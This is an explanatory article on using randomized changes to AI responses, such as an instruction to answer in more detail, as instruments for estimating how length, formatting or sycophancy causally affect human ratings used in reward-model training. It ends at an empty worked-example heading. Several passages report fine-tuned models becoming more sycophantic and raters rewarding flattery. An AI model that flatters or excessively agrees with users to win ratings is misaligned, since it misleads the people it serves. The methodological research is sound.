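# Randomized perturbations of AI responses as instruments for estimating what human raters value

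## What ratings of AI responses reveal, and why correlations mislead

AI developers train their assistants partly on human judgment. People rate responses or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. These ratings often rise with measurable properties of the response, such as its length, its formatting, or how much it agrees with the user. Such a correlation does not show that people value the property. Longer answers may win because they contain more facts, in which case a model that learns to write more words has learned the wrong thing.

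One remedy is to change responses at random. A researcher might add "answer in more detail" to the model's instructions for a randomly chosen half of the responses, and use that random assignment to separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever normally comes with it. Statisticians call a random assignment used this way an instrumental variable, or instrument. Researchers have proposed this design for AI responses and carried out parts of it in experiments, but as of December 2026 nobody has published a complete application to human ratings.

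### How developers collect ratings and train on them

In some studies, participants score each response. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. A participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, and at each later turn the participant rated two new answers from it.

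In other studies, raters make a choice. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a project in which people in the UK and US talk to two anonymised models about whatever matters to them and then pick a winner. Prolific, which recruits research participants, had collected 50,769 decisive votes by June 2026.

A reward model turns such judgments into a training signal. It is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, treats each choice as a noisy reading of the difference between two rewards:

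$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a one-unit lead gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance. Training adjusts $r$ until the responses that people chose get high probabilities. Only differences in reward matter, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to write responses that $r$ scores highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the same pairs.

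This procedure can't distinguish a feature that made a response win from one that happened to accompany the winning feature, because either will raise $r$ if it helps to predict the choice. When Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on the PRISM ratings, its opening responses grew from 306 to 355 characters on average. Another AI model also rated the fine-tuned versions half a point higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), on a ten-point scale, than the versions without this training. People preferred the fine-tuned versions, but that preference alone doesn't show whether the extra words caused it.

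### Length, facts and the effect of a feature

A response feature is a measurable property of a response. Measuring it requires a rule that reduces the text to a number or a category, which Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call a codebook function in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. Their example reduces a political candidate's biography to whether the candidate is a lawyer. Length can be measured by counting words, but "agrees with the user" has no single correct rule. Somebody has to write one, and any claim about the feature is about agreement as that rule defines it.

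To define the effect of length, suppose that a response is either short or long. In case $i$, a particular person rates a response on a particular occasion. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the rating they would give the long version and $Y_i(0)$ the rating they would give the short one. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The causal effect of length in that case is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average effect is $E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$. Nobody observes both ratings for the same case, so researchers must compare different cases, and those with long responses may differ from those with short ones in other ways.

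If raters gave five points for every correct fact and nothing for length, and short answers averaged three facts while long ones averaged five, long answers would score ten points higher on average. Padding a short answer with empty sentences would still gain nothing. The number of facts is a confounder because it affects the rating and varies with length. Confounders can also lie outside the text. For example, a familiar topic might lead to a longer answer and also make the rater more satisfied.

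### Three meanings of "what raters value"

"What raters value" can mean what moves their ratings, what they say matters to them, or what they would reward if they knew the relevant facts. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length would leave open which of these it measures. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes similar distinctions among possible goals for an AI system, including expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those a person's behaviour shows) and informed preferences (those the person would have if rational and informed).

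People's stated preferences can differ from their choices because preferences are hard to put into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Agents given the past choices predicted people's choices better than agents given the instructions, but the gap nearly closed where the instructions resembled AI-generated ones. But *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a person may want an agent to follow their stated judgments precisely because their own actions fall short of them.

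Ratings diverge from informed preferences when the rater lacks relevant information. For example, a rater who cannot check a claim may reward a confident falsehood. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, because they may be misinformed, underspecified, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. Gabriel notes that informed preferences also have problems, since reaching them means applying a corrective filter to observed preferences, and a fully informed person can still want to do harm.

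Raters may sometimes have no settled preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same PRISM participant had rated. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. If this inconsistency is pure noise, it makes estimates of an average effect less precise but doesn't bias them. It does mean a feature can change ratings even when no rater has a settled view about it.

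An instrument identifies what causes ratings to change. Learning what raters say they prioritize requires a survey. Learning their informed preferences requires informed ratings, which an experimenter could collect by, for instance, telling raters which answers are correct before they score them. A precise estimate that flattery raises uninformed raters' scores by four points would still describe only uninformed raters.

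### What the PRISM ratings show

The most detailed correlational study so far is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 reanalysis of PRISM by Chen, Zheng and Zhu. They used the opening turns of 7,978 conversations, in which 1,396 participants had rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. They computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were proxies for attributes whose importance participants had rated in a survey beforehand, such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and formatting.

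Their regression splits the score of response $j$ in conversation $c$ into parts:

$$\text{score}_{jc} = a_c + b_1 f_{1,jc} + \dots + b_{12} f_{12,jc} + \text{model}_{jc} + \text{position}_{jc} + e_{jc}.$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_{12}$ are the twelve features, and $e$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. The term $a_c$ accounts for everything the responses in one conversation share, including the prompt, the participant, and how generously the participant rated that day. The model and position terms account for the average popularity of the model that wrote the response and the effect of the response's position on the screen. Each $b_k$ is the association between feature $k$ and the score among responses to the same prompt, given the other features.

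Length had the largest coefficient: an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 5.56 more points (standard error 0.31), compared with 3.69 for similarity between response and prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer points. These differences are modest, given that the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. Model and position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%.

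Chen and colleagues found that people who ranked an attribute higher among their priorities in the survey did not, on average, give more weight to its text proxy (the interaction was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). But these people did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute, such as factuality. To measure this, the researchers averaged the other participants' perceptions of each model. The effect was 0.85 points, with a standard error of 0.23, in a regression that included the different measures together. In a separate check, the link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

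So people probably knew what they wanted, but the text proxies measured it badly. The proxy for factuality, which counted numbers and capitalised words, had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response. The perception measure also needs some caution, because it averages over many raters, which makes it steadier than a measure of a single text, and it covers only responses that somebody had chosen as the best. People's concrete comments about length were also consistent with their ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their feedback on other conversations gave length less weight when rating.

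### Why controlling for prompt and model is not enough

The 5.56 points are not a reliable estimate of the effect of length, even though the regression compares answers to the same prompt and controls for the model. These controls remove only what is constant within a conversation or constant for a model. A model that knows a lot about Portuguese tax law, for example, will write a longer and better answer to a question about it. The length coefficient includes the effect of that extra quality, because the model control captures only average popularity across all topics and the prompt is the same for every competing model.

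Controlling for the quality directly would work if one could measure it, but PRISM has no independent count of correct facts per response, and the word-and-number proxy is too crude to replace one. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, which fits equally well whether long answers contain more facts or only seem to. Controlling for these perceptions would not settle the question, because if length itself makes a response seem factual, the control would remove part of the effect of length that one wants to estimate.

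In the later turns of PRISM, both answers came from the same model, which makes for a closer comparison. The length coefficient there fell to 1.84, as we would expect if differences between models had inflated the larger figure. But the later turns also differ in other ways, and two samples from one model can still differ in how much they get right.

Kirk and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they invited 530 PRISM participants back. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant chose it. Over a whole conversation, even the direction of causation was unclear, because people talk longer to a model they like and so get more text from it. Longer responses also tended to be more specific, more sycophantic and chummier. When the researchers included these traits and length in one regression, specificity was the strongest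 predictor of ratings, which hints that raters were responding to content and not only to length.

In other datasets, the correlation disappears or reverses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that preferred and rejected responses in its human feedback had about the same average length. In Prolific's data, the more verbose answer was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.94, or 0.96 after adjusting for each model's overall strength. A likely reason is that the PRISM researchers told their models to stay under 50 words, so an extra sentence could usually add something, whereas an unrestricted model can pad. Prolific also used an AI model to judge verbosity, and its judgments may reflect padding more than word count. The datasets differ in formatting too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in general data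 from public model-comparison sites and to 20% in PRISM. If these studies measured one fixed taste for length, their results should not depend so much on what else was in the responses.

The correlation between sycophancy and winning, by contrast, shrinks but does not disappear after controlling for model strength. Across all of Prolific's votes, a one-standard-deviation lead in sycophancy went with 1.33 times the odds of winning. Controlling for model strength, which was related to sycophancy, reduced this to 1.12. Prolific treats the remaining association as a reward for flattery. That may well be right, but the responses also differed in other ways, and statistical controls cannot show how much of the association would remain if only the flattery changed.

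### The assumptions behind a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what would have to be true for preference data to support causal conclusions. They treat the prompt and the two responses together as the treatment, and write $L(x; y, y')$ for the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$. Three assumptions then suffice:

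- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make for the texts they actually saw.
- *Unconfoundedness*: who sees which texts is unrelated to what they would choose, or $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y')$.
- *Positivity*: every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

Under these conditions the average choice in the data equals the average potential choice, $E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']$.

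Positivity cannot hold for whole texts, because almost none of the possible texts will ever appear in a dataset. The two researchers therefore replace it with assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* requires a set of features that captures everything about a text that affects its reward. *Latent positivity* requires that all combinations of those features can occur. Length fails this second requirement, because complete answers are rarely short. When two features nearly always occur together, the data contain few cases that could separate their effects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons and had this problem with explicit and implicit agreement with the user. The effects of these two features were so hard to separate that the individual estimates may be unreliable.

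Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a simulation to measure how much such correlations harm reward models. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on samples in which they varied the correlation between the two scores, which was 0.63 in the original dataset. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.9 lowered accuracy on new data of the same kind only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on such data would hardly have noticed the problem. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

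Unconfoundedness fails because, in most preference data, people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and like them. Lay users ask simpler questions and might dislike the same jargon. In the pooled data, raters then appear to prefer technical answers, and a reward model trained on that data cannot detect that the preference depends on who asked.

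They tested a version of this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group mostly on its own type of prompt. They added synthetic labels for the missing combinations so that they could vary the correlation between prompt type and objective. On mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater facing a prompt that invites harm, a standard reward model picked the correct response 60.0% of the time when the two were uncorrelated and 54.9% when they were perfectly correlated. A purpose-built architecture did better at every level of partial correlation but dropped to 53.5% when the correlation was perfect. All these models were also given each rater's objective, which real datasets seldom record.

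PRISM participants wrote their own prompts too. The reanalysis avoids the crudest form of the problem by comparing answers within one conversation, so an expert's scores are never compared with a novice's. But the length weight it estimates is still an average over people judging topics they picked, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects. The data don't show how the same people would weigh length on somebody else's questions.

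Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses to raters the gold standard, and they urge researchers to collect pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. The second proposal matters more for estimating how raters value length. Randomly assigning finished responses to raters breaks the link between who is reading and what they read, but the longer responses still contain additional facts, so researchers have to vary length itself to isolate its effect.

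A researcher can't lengthen a response without changing anything else about it, but can randomise an instruction to write more. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model receives this instruction for each response. The toss is independent of the topic, the rater, how well the model understands the question and any other pre-existing confounder, including those nobody thought to measure. On average, the two groups of responses therefore differ only because of the instruction. If the instruction makes responses longer and affects ratings only through length, dividing the average change in ratings by the average change in length gives an estimate of length's effect on ratings. The second condition may fail, because a model told to write more may also add facts, caveats or headings.

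## Choosing a perturbation and assigning it at random

### Encouragement designs in medicine and education

When researchers cannot assign a treatment, they can sometimes randomly encourage people to take it, which statisticians call an encouragement design. A US primary-care practice ran such an experiment on the flu vaccine between 1978 and 1980. Health officials already recommended the vaccine for high-risk adults, so withholding it was hard to justify. Instead, the practice randomly chose some of its doctors to receive a computer-generated reminder whenever an eligible patient had an appointment.

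*Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed the records of 2,893 patients from 1980. Among patients whose doctors got reminders, 30.7% had a flu shot, compared with 19.0% of the others. In the reminder group, 7.8% were hospitalised for respiratory problems, compared with 9.2% of the other patients. That difference of 1.4 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of the reminder, whether or not it led to a shot. Vaccinated and unvaccinated patients were hospitalised at almost the same rate (8.4% and 8.5%), but the vaccinated patients were older and more of them had chronic lung disease.

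To credit the vaccine with the improvement, we have to assume that the reminder affected health only through the shot. Hirano and colleagues doubted this assumption, which is called the exclusion restriction. They estimated that about 12% of patients were "compliers", who would get a shot only if their doctor received a reminder, while 19% would get one regardless and 69% would not get one either way. Under the exclusion restriction, the reminder should have had no effect on the 19%. But when they allowed for an effect on that group, they estimated that its hospitalisation fell by 5.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for compliers. Both estimates were very uncertain. One possible explanation is that the reminder also prompted doctors to give other advice or to vaccinate earlier.

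Education researchers have used the same design. Powers and Swinton (1985), in *The Impact of Self-Study on GRE Test Performance*, encouraged randomly selected test takers to prepare with practice materials and detected no practically significant effect on scores. This suggests that sending out the materials does little to raise scores, but it doesn't show whether studying works, because the encouragement may not have led many people to study more. Holland (1988), in *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*, used encouragement designs as the simplest case in which a cause acts both directly and through another cause. For example, encouragement could raise scores by making people study, or directly by making them more confident.

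### From patients to AI responses

In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out that changing a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message) works similarly. An instruction to be friendly raises friendliness on average but not in every response. The parts of the two designs correspond as follows.

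| Part of the design | Flu vaccine | AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random encouragement | Reminder to the doctor | Instruction to the model, such as "answer in more detail" |
| Treatment | Flu shot | Response feature, such as length |
| Outcome | Hospitalisation | Rating |
| Source of noncompliance | Doctor and patient | Model |
| Main confounders | Patient's health | Other properties of the text |

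In the vaccine study, people decided whether to act on the encouragement. Here, noncompliance comes from the model, which may write a long answer without the instruction or a short one despite it. Raters read whatever text appears and need never learn that an instruction existed. This makes blinding much easier than in other encouragement designs, where Hirano and colleagues note that it is typically impossible.

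With an AI model, researchers can also generate a response under each condition and measure both before anyone rates them. In the vaccine study, a patient's doctor either got the reminder or did not, so nobody could identify the individual compliers. In some pairs of AI responses, the two will be equally long. If raters still prefer the instructed version in those pairs, something other than length must be responsible.

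The confounders differ too. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) relies on randomly assigning texts to readers, which removes only confounding from outside the text. An instruction that changes a text's length can also change its other features, whereas a reminder cannot change how ill a patient was beforehand.

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, formalise this structure. A random prompt $P_i$ leads the model to write a text $X_i$. The feature under study, $T_i = g_T(X_i)$, and the confounding features, $U_i = g_U(X_i)$, are both functions of that text, and the person's response is $Y_i(X_i)$. Randomisation makes $P_i$ independent of $Y_i(x)$, the rating person $i$ would give to any particular text $x$, but $P_i$ can still affect $U_i$. Language models learn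 which concepts occur together in real text, so an instruction about one concept can shift others. Imai and Nakamura therefore adjust for $U_i$ using the model's internal representation of each text, and do not use the prompt as an instrument for $T_i$.

Their method requires separability, meaning that researchers can change the feature without changing the confounding features. Length is separable from the number of facts, because padding lengthens an answer without adding facts. When a user has said something false, agreement is not separable from accuracy, because any response that agrees is wrong. A study of how raters value agreement would therefore do better to use questions of taste or opinion.

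### Ways to change a response

An instruction in the system prompt is the easiest perturbation to apply, and it works on any model that accepts instructions. It can target almost any feature that a sentence can describe. Its strength depends on the wording and on the question. For example, "answer in more detail" will do little to change the answer when the user asks for a capital city. Instructions also tend to have the most side effects, because the model writes a new response. A request for warmth may add praise. Imai and Nakamura warn that people may have to read the texts to code the feature, unless the researcher trusts that the model followed the prompt.

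A second model can instead rewrite a finished response. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to change one property of a text, for example by making it angrier, while preserving the others. This is more likely to keep the facts intact than generating a new answer to the question. But the rewriter may also correct mistakes, smooth the prose or add its own favourite phrases, and if it rewrites only the treated responses, raters may react to these changes. It is fairer to compare the rewrite with a version that has been rewritten back, because both then contain the rewriter's habits. Guo and colleagues inspected their rewrites by hand and saw no significant bias, but they advise anyone using the method to validate their particular rewrite. Their tests used simulated reactions, so they do not show whether human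 readers would notice side effects.

Direct edits give the most control. A short program can reliably remove headings, add a fixed disclaimer or place every answer in the same template. Direct edits suit formatting and other surface features better than length, because adding a stock paragraph to every response mostly measures what raters think of that paragraph. Even a formatting edit can damage the text, for instance when removing bullet points leaves a string of fragments.

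Another option is to use the randomness already present in AI models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Athey and colleagues propose recording the features of two responses, the one the user saw and another the model could equally well have shown, and call each such case a "micro experiment". The responses are natural and need no special instruction, but they may hardly differ in the feature of interest. Athey and colleagues drop pairs that do not differ at all because they would dilute the estimate.

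The estimate also includes the effect of everything that accompanies the feature. Suppose a rating depends on length, with weight $\beta_c$, and on the number of facts, with weight $\beta_s$, and that these weights are the same for everyone. Let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ be the amounts by which the longer response exceeds the shorter one in length and facts. A linear example in the paper implies that the estimated effect per unit of length is

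$$\theta = \beta_c + \beta_s\,\frac{E[\Delta_s]}{E[\Delta_c]}.$$

Suppose raters give five points for each fact and nothing for length. If the longer response has on average 100 more words and one more fact, the estimated effect of 100 extra words is five points. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is the one that matters to a platform deciding whether to steer its algorithm towards the feature, since the accompanying changes would come too. However, it does not show whether raters value length itself.

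Researchers can increase the difference in length by generating several responses and selecting the longest and shortest, but the longer one will still contain extra facts. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, produces more varied responses but doesn't change any chosen feature in a known direction.

### Steering internal representations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene on its computations while it writes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, built a pipeline for doing this. They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find features that distinguish two kinds of text, such as civil and uncivil speech, and keep those with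 a clear meaning. Then they increase the chosen feature $\phi$ as the model writes:

$$z'_\phi = z_\phi + \alpha \lVert a \rVert_2.$$

Here $z_\phi$ is the feature's original activation, $\lVert a \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the model's activity at that point, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Scaling the change by $\lVert a \rVert_2$ keeps it proportionate in different contexts.

Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three open models, using 25 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.2. Some features grew steadily with $\alpha$, while others barely responded, or did nothing until $\alpha$ reached a threshold and then jumped. In all three models, steering worked best in the middle layers, but the text was also least coherent there. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, a score for how strongly and proportionally features responded to steering averaged 1.71 in the middle layer, 0.44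 in an early layer and 0.92 in a late one. Average coherence, which another AI model rated from 0 to 3, was 2.41 in the middle layer, 2.59 in the early layer and 2.51 in the late one. That drop is small, but it could bias an estimate because raters may well penalise incoherence.

Steering can also change related features, which are difficult to control for. An embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text, contains these features but can also be used to predict almost perfectly whether the steered feature is high or low. Controlling for the whole embedding therefore leaves no comparable texts that differ in that feature. Feldman and colleagues instead remove the information about the steered feature from the embedding before controlling for it. In simulations with a known average effect, this substantially reduced the error.

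Those simulations used synthetic outcomes, so the pipeline has not yet been tested with human raters. It also does not use an instrument. It compares texts in the top and bottom fifths of measured intensity, which depends partly on a text's context as well as on $\alpha$. A researcher could assign $\alpha$ at random and use that assignment as an instrument. The researcher would also need to measure the feature in the finished text, because the pipeline's intensity score comes from the model's internal activity and a change there may not be visible to a reader.

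### When an instrument is unnecessary

If researchers can set a feature exactly and hold everything else fixed, they can randomise the feature itself. To learn whether raters like bold type, for example, they can show the same words with or without it and compare the average ratings.

A conjoint design extends this to several features at once. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, describe how political scientists use it: they build profiles of, say, election candidates from randomly chosen attributes and ask people to choose between them. An AI response could likewise appear with or without headings, a disclaimer and a greeting, which makes eight versions. The usual quantity of interest is the average marginal component effect. When the attributes are independent, the effect of headings is

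$$\text{AMCE} = \mu(\text{headings}) - \mu(\text{no headings}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average outcome across all versions with that formatting. The result depends on what else is in the mix. If headings help only when there is a disclaimer, their average effect will be larger in a study where more responses have one.

Conjoint designs are harder to use when the features interact or constrain each other. Athey and colleagues point out that experiments varying many features need large samples to accommodate the interactions, and that some combinations make no sense. We would learn little about how people rate normal responses from a one-sentence answer with five headings, for instance. AI raters could enlarge the sample, but Hung and colleagues found them unreliable when they replicated six published conjoint studies with older models such as GPT-4o. The simulated participants sometimes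 reproduced the direction of an effect, but did poorly on its size and on differences between groups.

A developer deciding whether to add "be warmer" to a system prompt may also care only about whether the instruction improves ratings. The intention-to-treat effect is enough for that decision, and estimating it doesn't require measuring warmth or assuming that nothing else changed. But the estimate applies to that wording on that model, and it would be a mistake to read it as the value of warmth, just as it may have been a mistake to credit the vaccine with the reminder's whole effect. An instrument is useful when researchers want the effect of a feature that they can influence but not set directly.

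### Random templates as an instrument for quality

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an instrument for the quality of a response. Fokoué suggests randomly assigning response templates that constrain the format independently of the content, and estimating the effect of quality on preference as

$$\hat\tau_{IV} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\text{Cov}(Z,D)},$$

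where $Z$ is the template, $D$ is the response (whose quality is the treatment of interest) and $Y$ is the person's preference. With two templates, this divides the difference in average preference by the difference in average quality.

A template that changes only the format fails both requirements for an instrument. It is not relevant, because it does not shift quality, and it violates the exclusion restriction, because format may affect ratings directly. Suppose a bulleted template raises ratings by three points and leaves quality unchanged. The formula divides three by zero. In a real sample, the two groups would differ slightly in quality by chance, so the estimate might be 30 points per unit of quality if that difference were 0.1, or minus 30 if it were minus 0.1.

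Defining $Y$ as people's true preference, which format might not affect, would not help, because researchers observe ratings and the denominator would be zero in either case. A template that also required evidence for each claim might improve quality, but it would still change the format.

Templates could be more useful for holding the format constant. A researcher could put every response in the same template and give the model a reliable reference document for a random half of the questions. The document would probably improve accuracy, and the template would prevent some changes in appearance. Length and confidence might still change, so the researcher would need to check the exclusion restriction.

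Fokoué's simulation does not test the proposal, since it contains no random templates or other instrument. A hidden variable in the simulation raises both content quality and length, while preference depends only on quality. A standard regression with a noisy measure of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero. Fokoué corrects this error with double machine learning, a method that uses flexible models to adjust for observed confounders.

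### A protocol

In a study of whether raters value length, for example, the researcher writes down how to measure length before collecting any ratings. The researcher also lists the other features that the instruction might change, such as the number of correct facts, headings and caveats. Fixing these measures in advance keeps the researcher from later choosing whichever ones give the most interesting result.

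A pilot can then test the instruction without any raters. The researcher generates several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, with and without "answer in more detail", and compares their features. This shows the size of the first stage, which determines how many ratings the study will need, and reveals the most obvious off-target changes. The researcher should also read some of the responses. If the model often begins with "Here is a more detailed answer", raters will be able to guess that the responses were manipulated, and the researcher should reword the instruction.

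The next step is to preregister the study by publishing the instruction, the measures, the planned analysis and the rules for excluding data. These rules should cover ties. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares pairs of AI-written texts and calculates win rates without the pairs that its judging panel called a tie. This is reasonable, but it can make a weak preference look strong. For example, if raters call 80 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest 12 to 8, the win rate is 60%.

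For the main study, the researcher generates both versions of the response to every prompt and measures their features. A separate coin toss for each rater and prompt then decides which version that rater sees. Comparing versions of the same prompt, which statisticians call blocking, prevents one version from getting the easier prompts by chance. Saving the response the rater did not see and the exact model version makes it possible to measure more features later.

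The number of independent random assignments matters more than the number of ratings. The vaccine study randomised doctors, not patients, and Hirano and colleagues warn that their standard errors may be too small because they had no record of which patients shared a doctor. A study that assigns the instruction once per rater has the same structure, so its analysis must treat each rater's scores as a group. Chen and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant for a similar reason. A study also needs many different texts, because researchers would learn a lot about one long answer and one short answer from a thousand ratings of them, but little about the effect of length. Conversations are harder to study because the first response affects what the user writes next. The simplest solution is to rate only the first response or keep the same assignment for the whole conversation.

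Raters should see the user's question and the response, but not the condition. If they compare two responses side by side, the order should be random. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which studied a different problem, 251 people judged which of two essays a human had written. Each pair contained one text from each condition, both arguing for the same position, in random left-right order. The judges had to wait ten seconds before answering, which discouraged careless clicking. They saw a 150-word preview, which they could expand. Such a preview would not work in a study of length, since responses of 200 and 400 words would look equally long to anyone who did not expand them.

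Finally, the analysis must keep the responses in which the model ignored the instruction. Dropping them would limit the instructed group to prompts on which the model had more to say, while the control group would still include the other prompts, so the comparison would no longer be randomized. The researcher can exclude a prompt based on both versions of the response if the rule was fixed in advance and removes the prompt from both groups.

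## Estimating the effect of a feature on ratings

For each rating, the researcher knows whether the model received the instruction ($Z_i$, which is 1 with the instruction and 0 without), how long the response was ($L_i$) and what score the rater gave ($Y_i$). The difference in average score between the two groups is the intention-to-treat effect of the instruction. Dividing it by the difference in average length gives the effect of length on the score, but this result can be trusted only under four conditions.

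### The four conditions

Each case has two potential lengths, $L_i(1)$ with the instruction and $L_i(0)$ without it. It also has a potential rating $Y_i(\ell, z)$ for every length $\ell$ and assignment $z$.

- *Random assignment*: $Z_i$ is independent of all these potential lengths and ratings.
- *Relevance*: the instruction changes the average length, so $E[L_i(1)] \neq E[L_i(0)]$.
- *Exclusion*: $Y_i(\ell,1) = Y_i(\ell,0)$, meaning that the instruction makes no difference to the rating once the length is fixed.
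- *Monotonicity*: $L_i(1) \geq L_i(0)$ in every case. The instruction may leave a response as long as it was, but it never shortens one.

A coin toss ensures random assignment, and comparing average lengths shows whether the instruction is relevant, though a small difference causes other problems. Exclusion is harder to ensure. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, combine it with random assignment in a single independence condition, and warn that randomising the instrument does not guarantee that condition. Even if the coin is fair, the model may add headings whenever it receives the instruction, and those headings could affect ratings separately from length.

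Imbens and Angrist show how monotonicity can fail with an example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. If one official admits more people overall, monotonicity requires that official to admit everyone the stricter one would have admitted. This is unlikely if the officials weigh several criteria differently. Randomly choosing which of two models answers a question would have the same problem, because the wordier model may still give the shorter answer to some questions. Adding an instruction to one model is safer, though "answer in detail" could occasionally shorten a response, for example by replacing a rambling answer with an organised list.

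### From two differences to one ratio

Suppose for now that an extra word has the same effect, $\beta$, in every case:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta L_i + u_i.$$

The term $u_i$ contains everything else that affects the rating, including the rater's mood and the number of correct facts. An ordinary regression of ratings on length estimates

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(L,Y)}{\text{Var}(L)} = \beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(L,u)}{\text{Var}(L)}.$$

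If longer responses tend to contain more facts, the last term is positive and the regression overstates the effect of length.

Now take the average of the first equation within each group and subtract one from the other:

$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = \beta\,\big(E[L \mid Z=1] - E[L \mid Z=0]\big) + \big(E[u \mid Z=1] - E[u \mid Z=0]\big).$$

Random assignment and exclusion together make the last bracket zero. The coin toss balances raters and prompts between the groups, and exclusion rules out any change in the other features of the text that raters care about. Relevance means that the difference in length is not zero, so we can divide by it:

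$$\beta = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[L \mid Z=1] - E[L \mid Z=0]}.$$

This is the Wald ratio, the intention-to-treat effect divided by the first stage. It is named after Wald's 1940 method for fitting a straight line by dividing the data into groups. In *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, Angrist and Imbens (1995) credit Durbin with first noticing in 1954 that it is also an instrumental-variable estimate. With two groups, the Wald ratio equals the ratio of covariances that Fokoué proposes for response templates.

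Two-stage least squares reaches the same number by a route that is easier to extend. In the first stage, the researcher regresses length on the assignment and calculates a predicted length for each response:

$$L_i = \pi_0 + \pi_1 Z_i + v_i, \qquad \hat L_i = \hat\pi_0 + \hat\pi_1 Z_i.$$

In the second stage, the researcher regresses the rating on the predicted length:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta \hat L_i + \text{error}_i.$$

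The predicted length varies only with the coin toss. Variation due to the topic, or to how much relevant information the model had, remains in $v_i$. With one binary instrument there are only two predicted lengths, so the second stage draws a line through the two group averages.

The longer route is worthwhile when there are covariates or several instruments. If the study blocks by prompt, the researcher can add an indicator for each prompt to both stages, which removes differences between easy and hard questions from the noise. If there are several instructions, such as "answer in detail" and "give examples", the first stage can include them all. The result is then a weighted average of the separate Wald ratios, as Burgess, Small and Thompson (2015), in *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, explain, and instructions that change length more get more weight.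 (Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as instruments, and much of the practical advice on these estimators comes from that field.)

### A worked example with invented numbers

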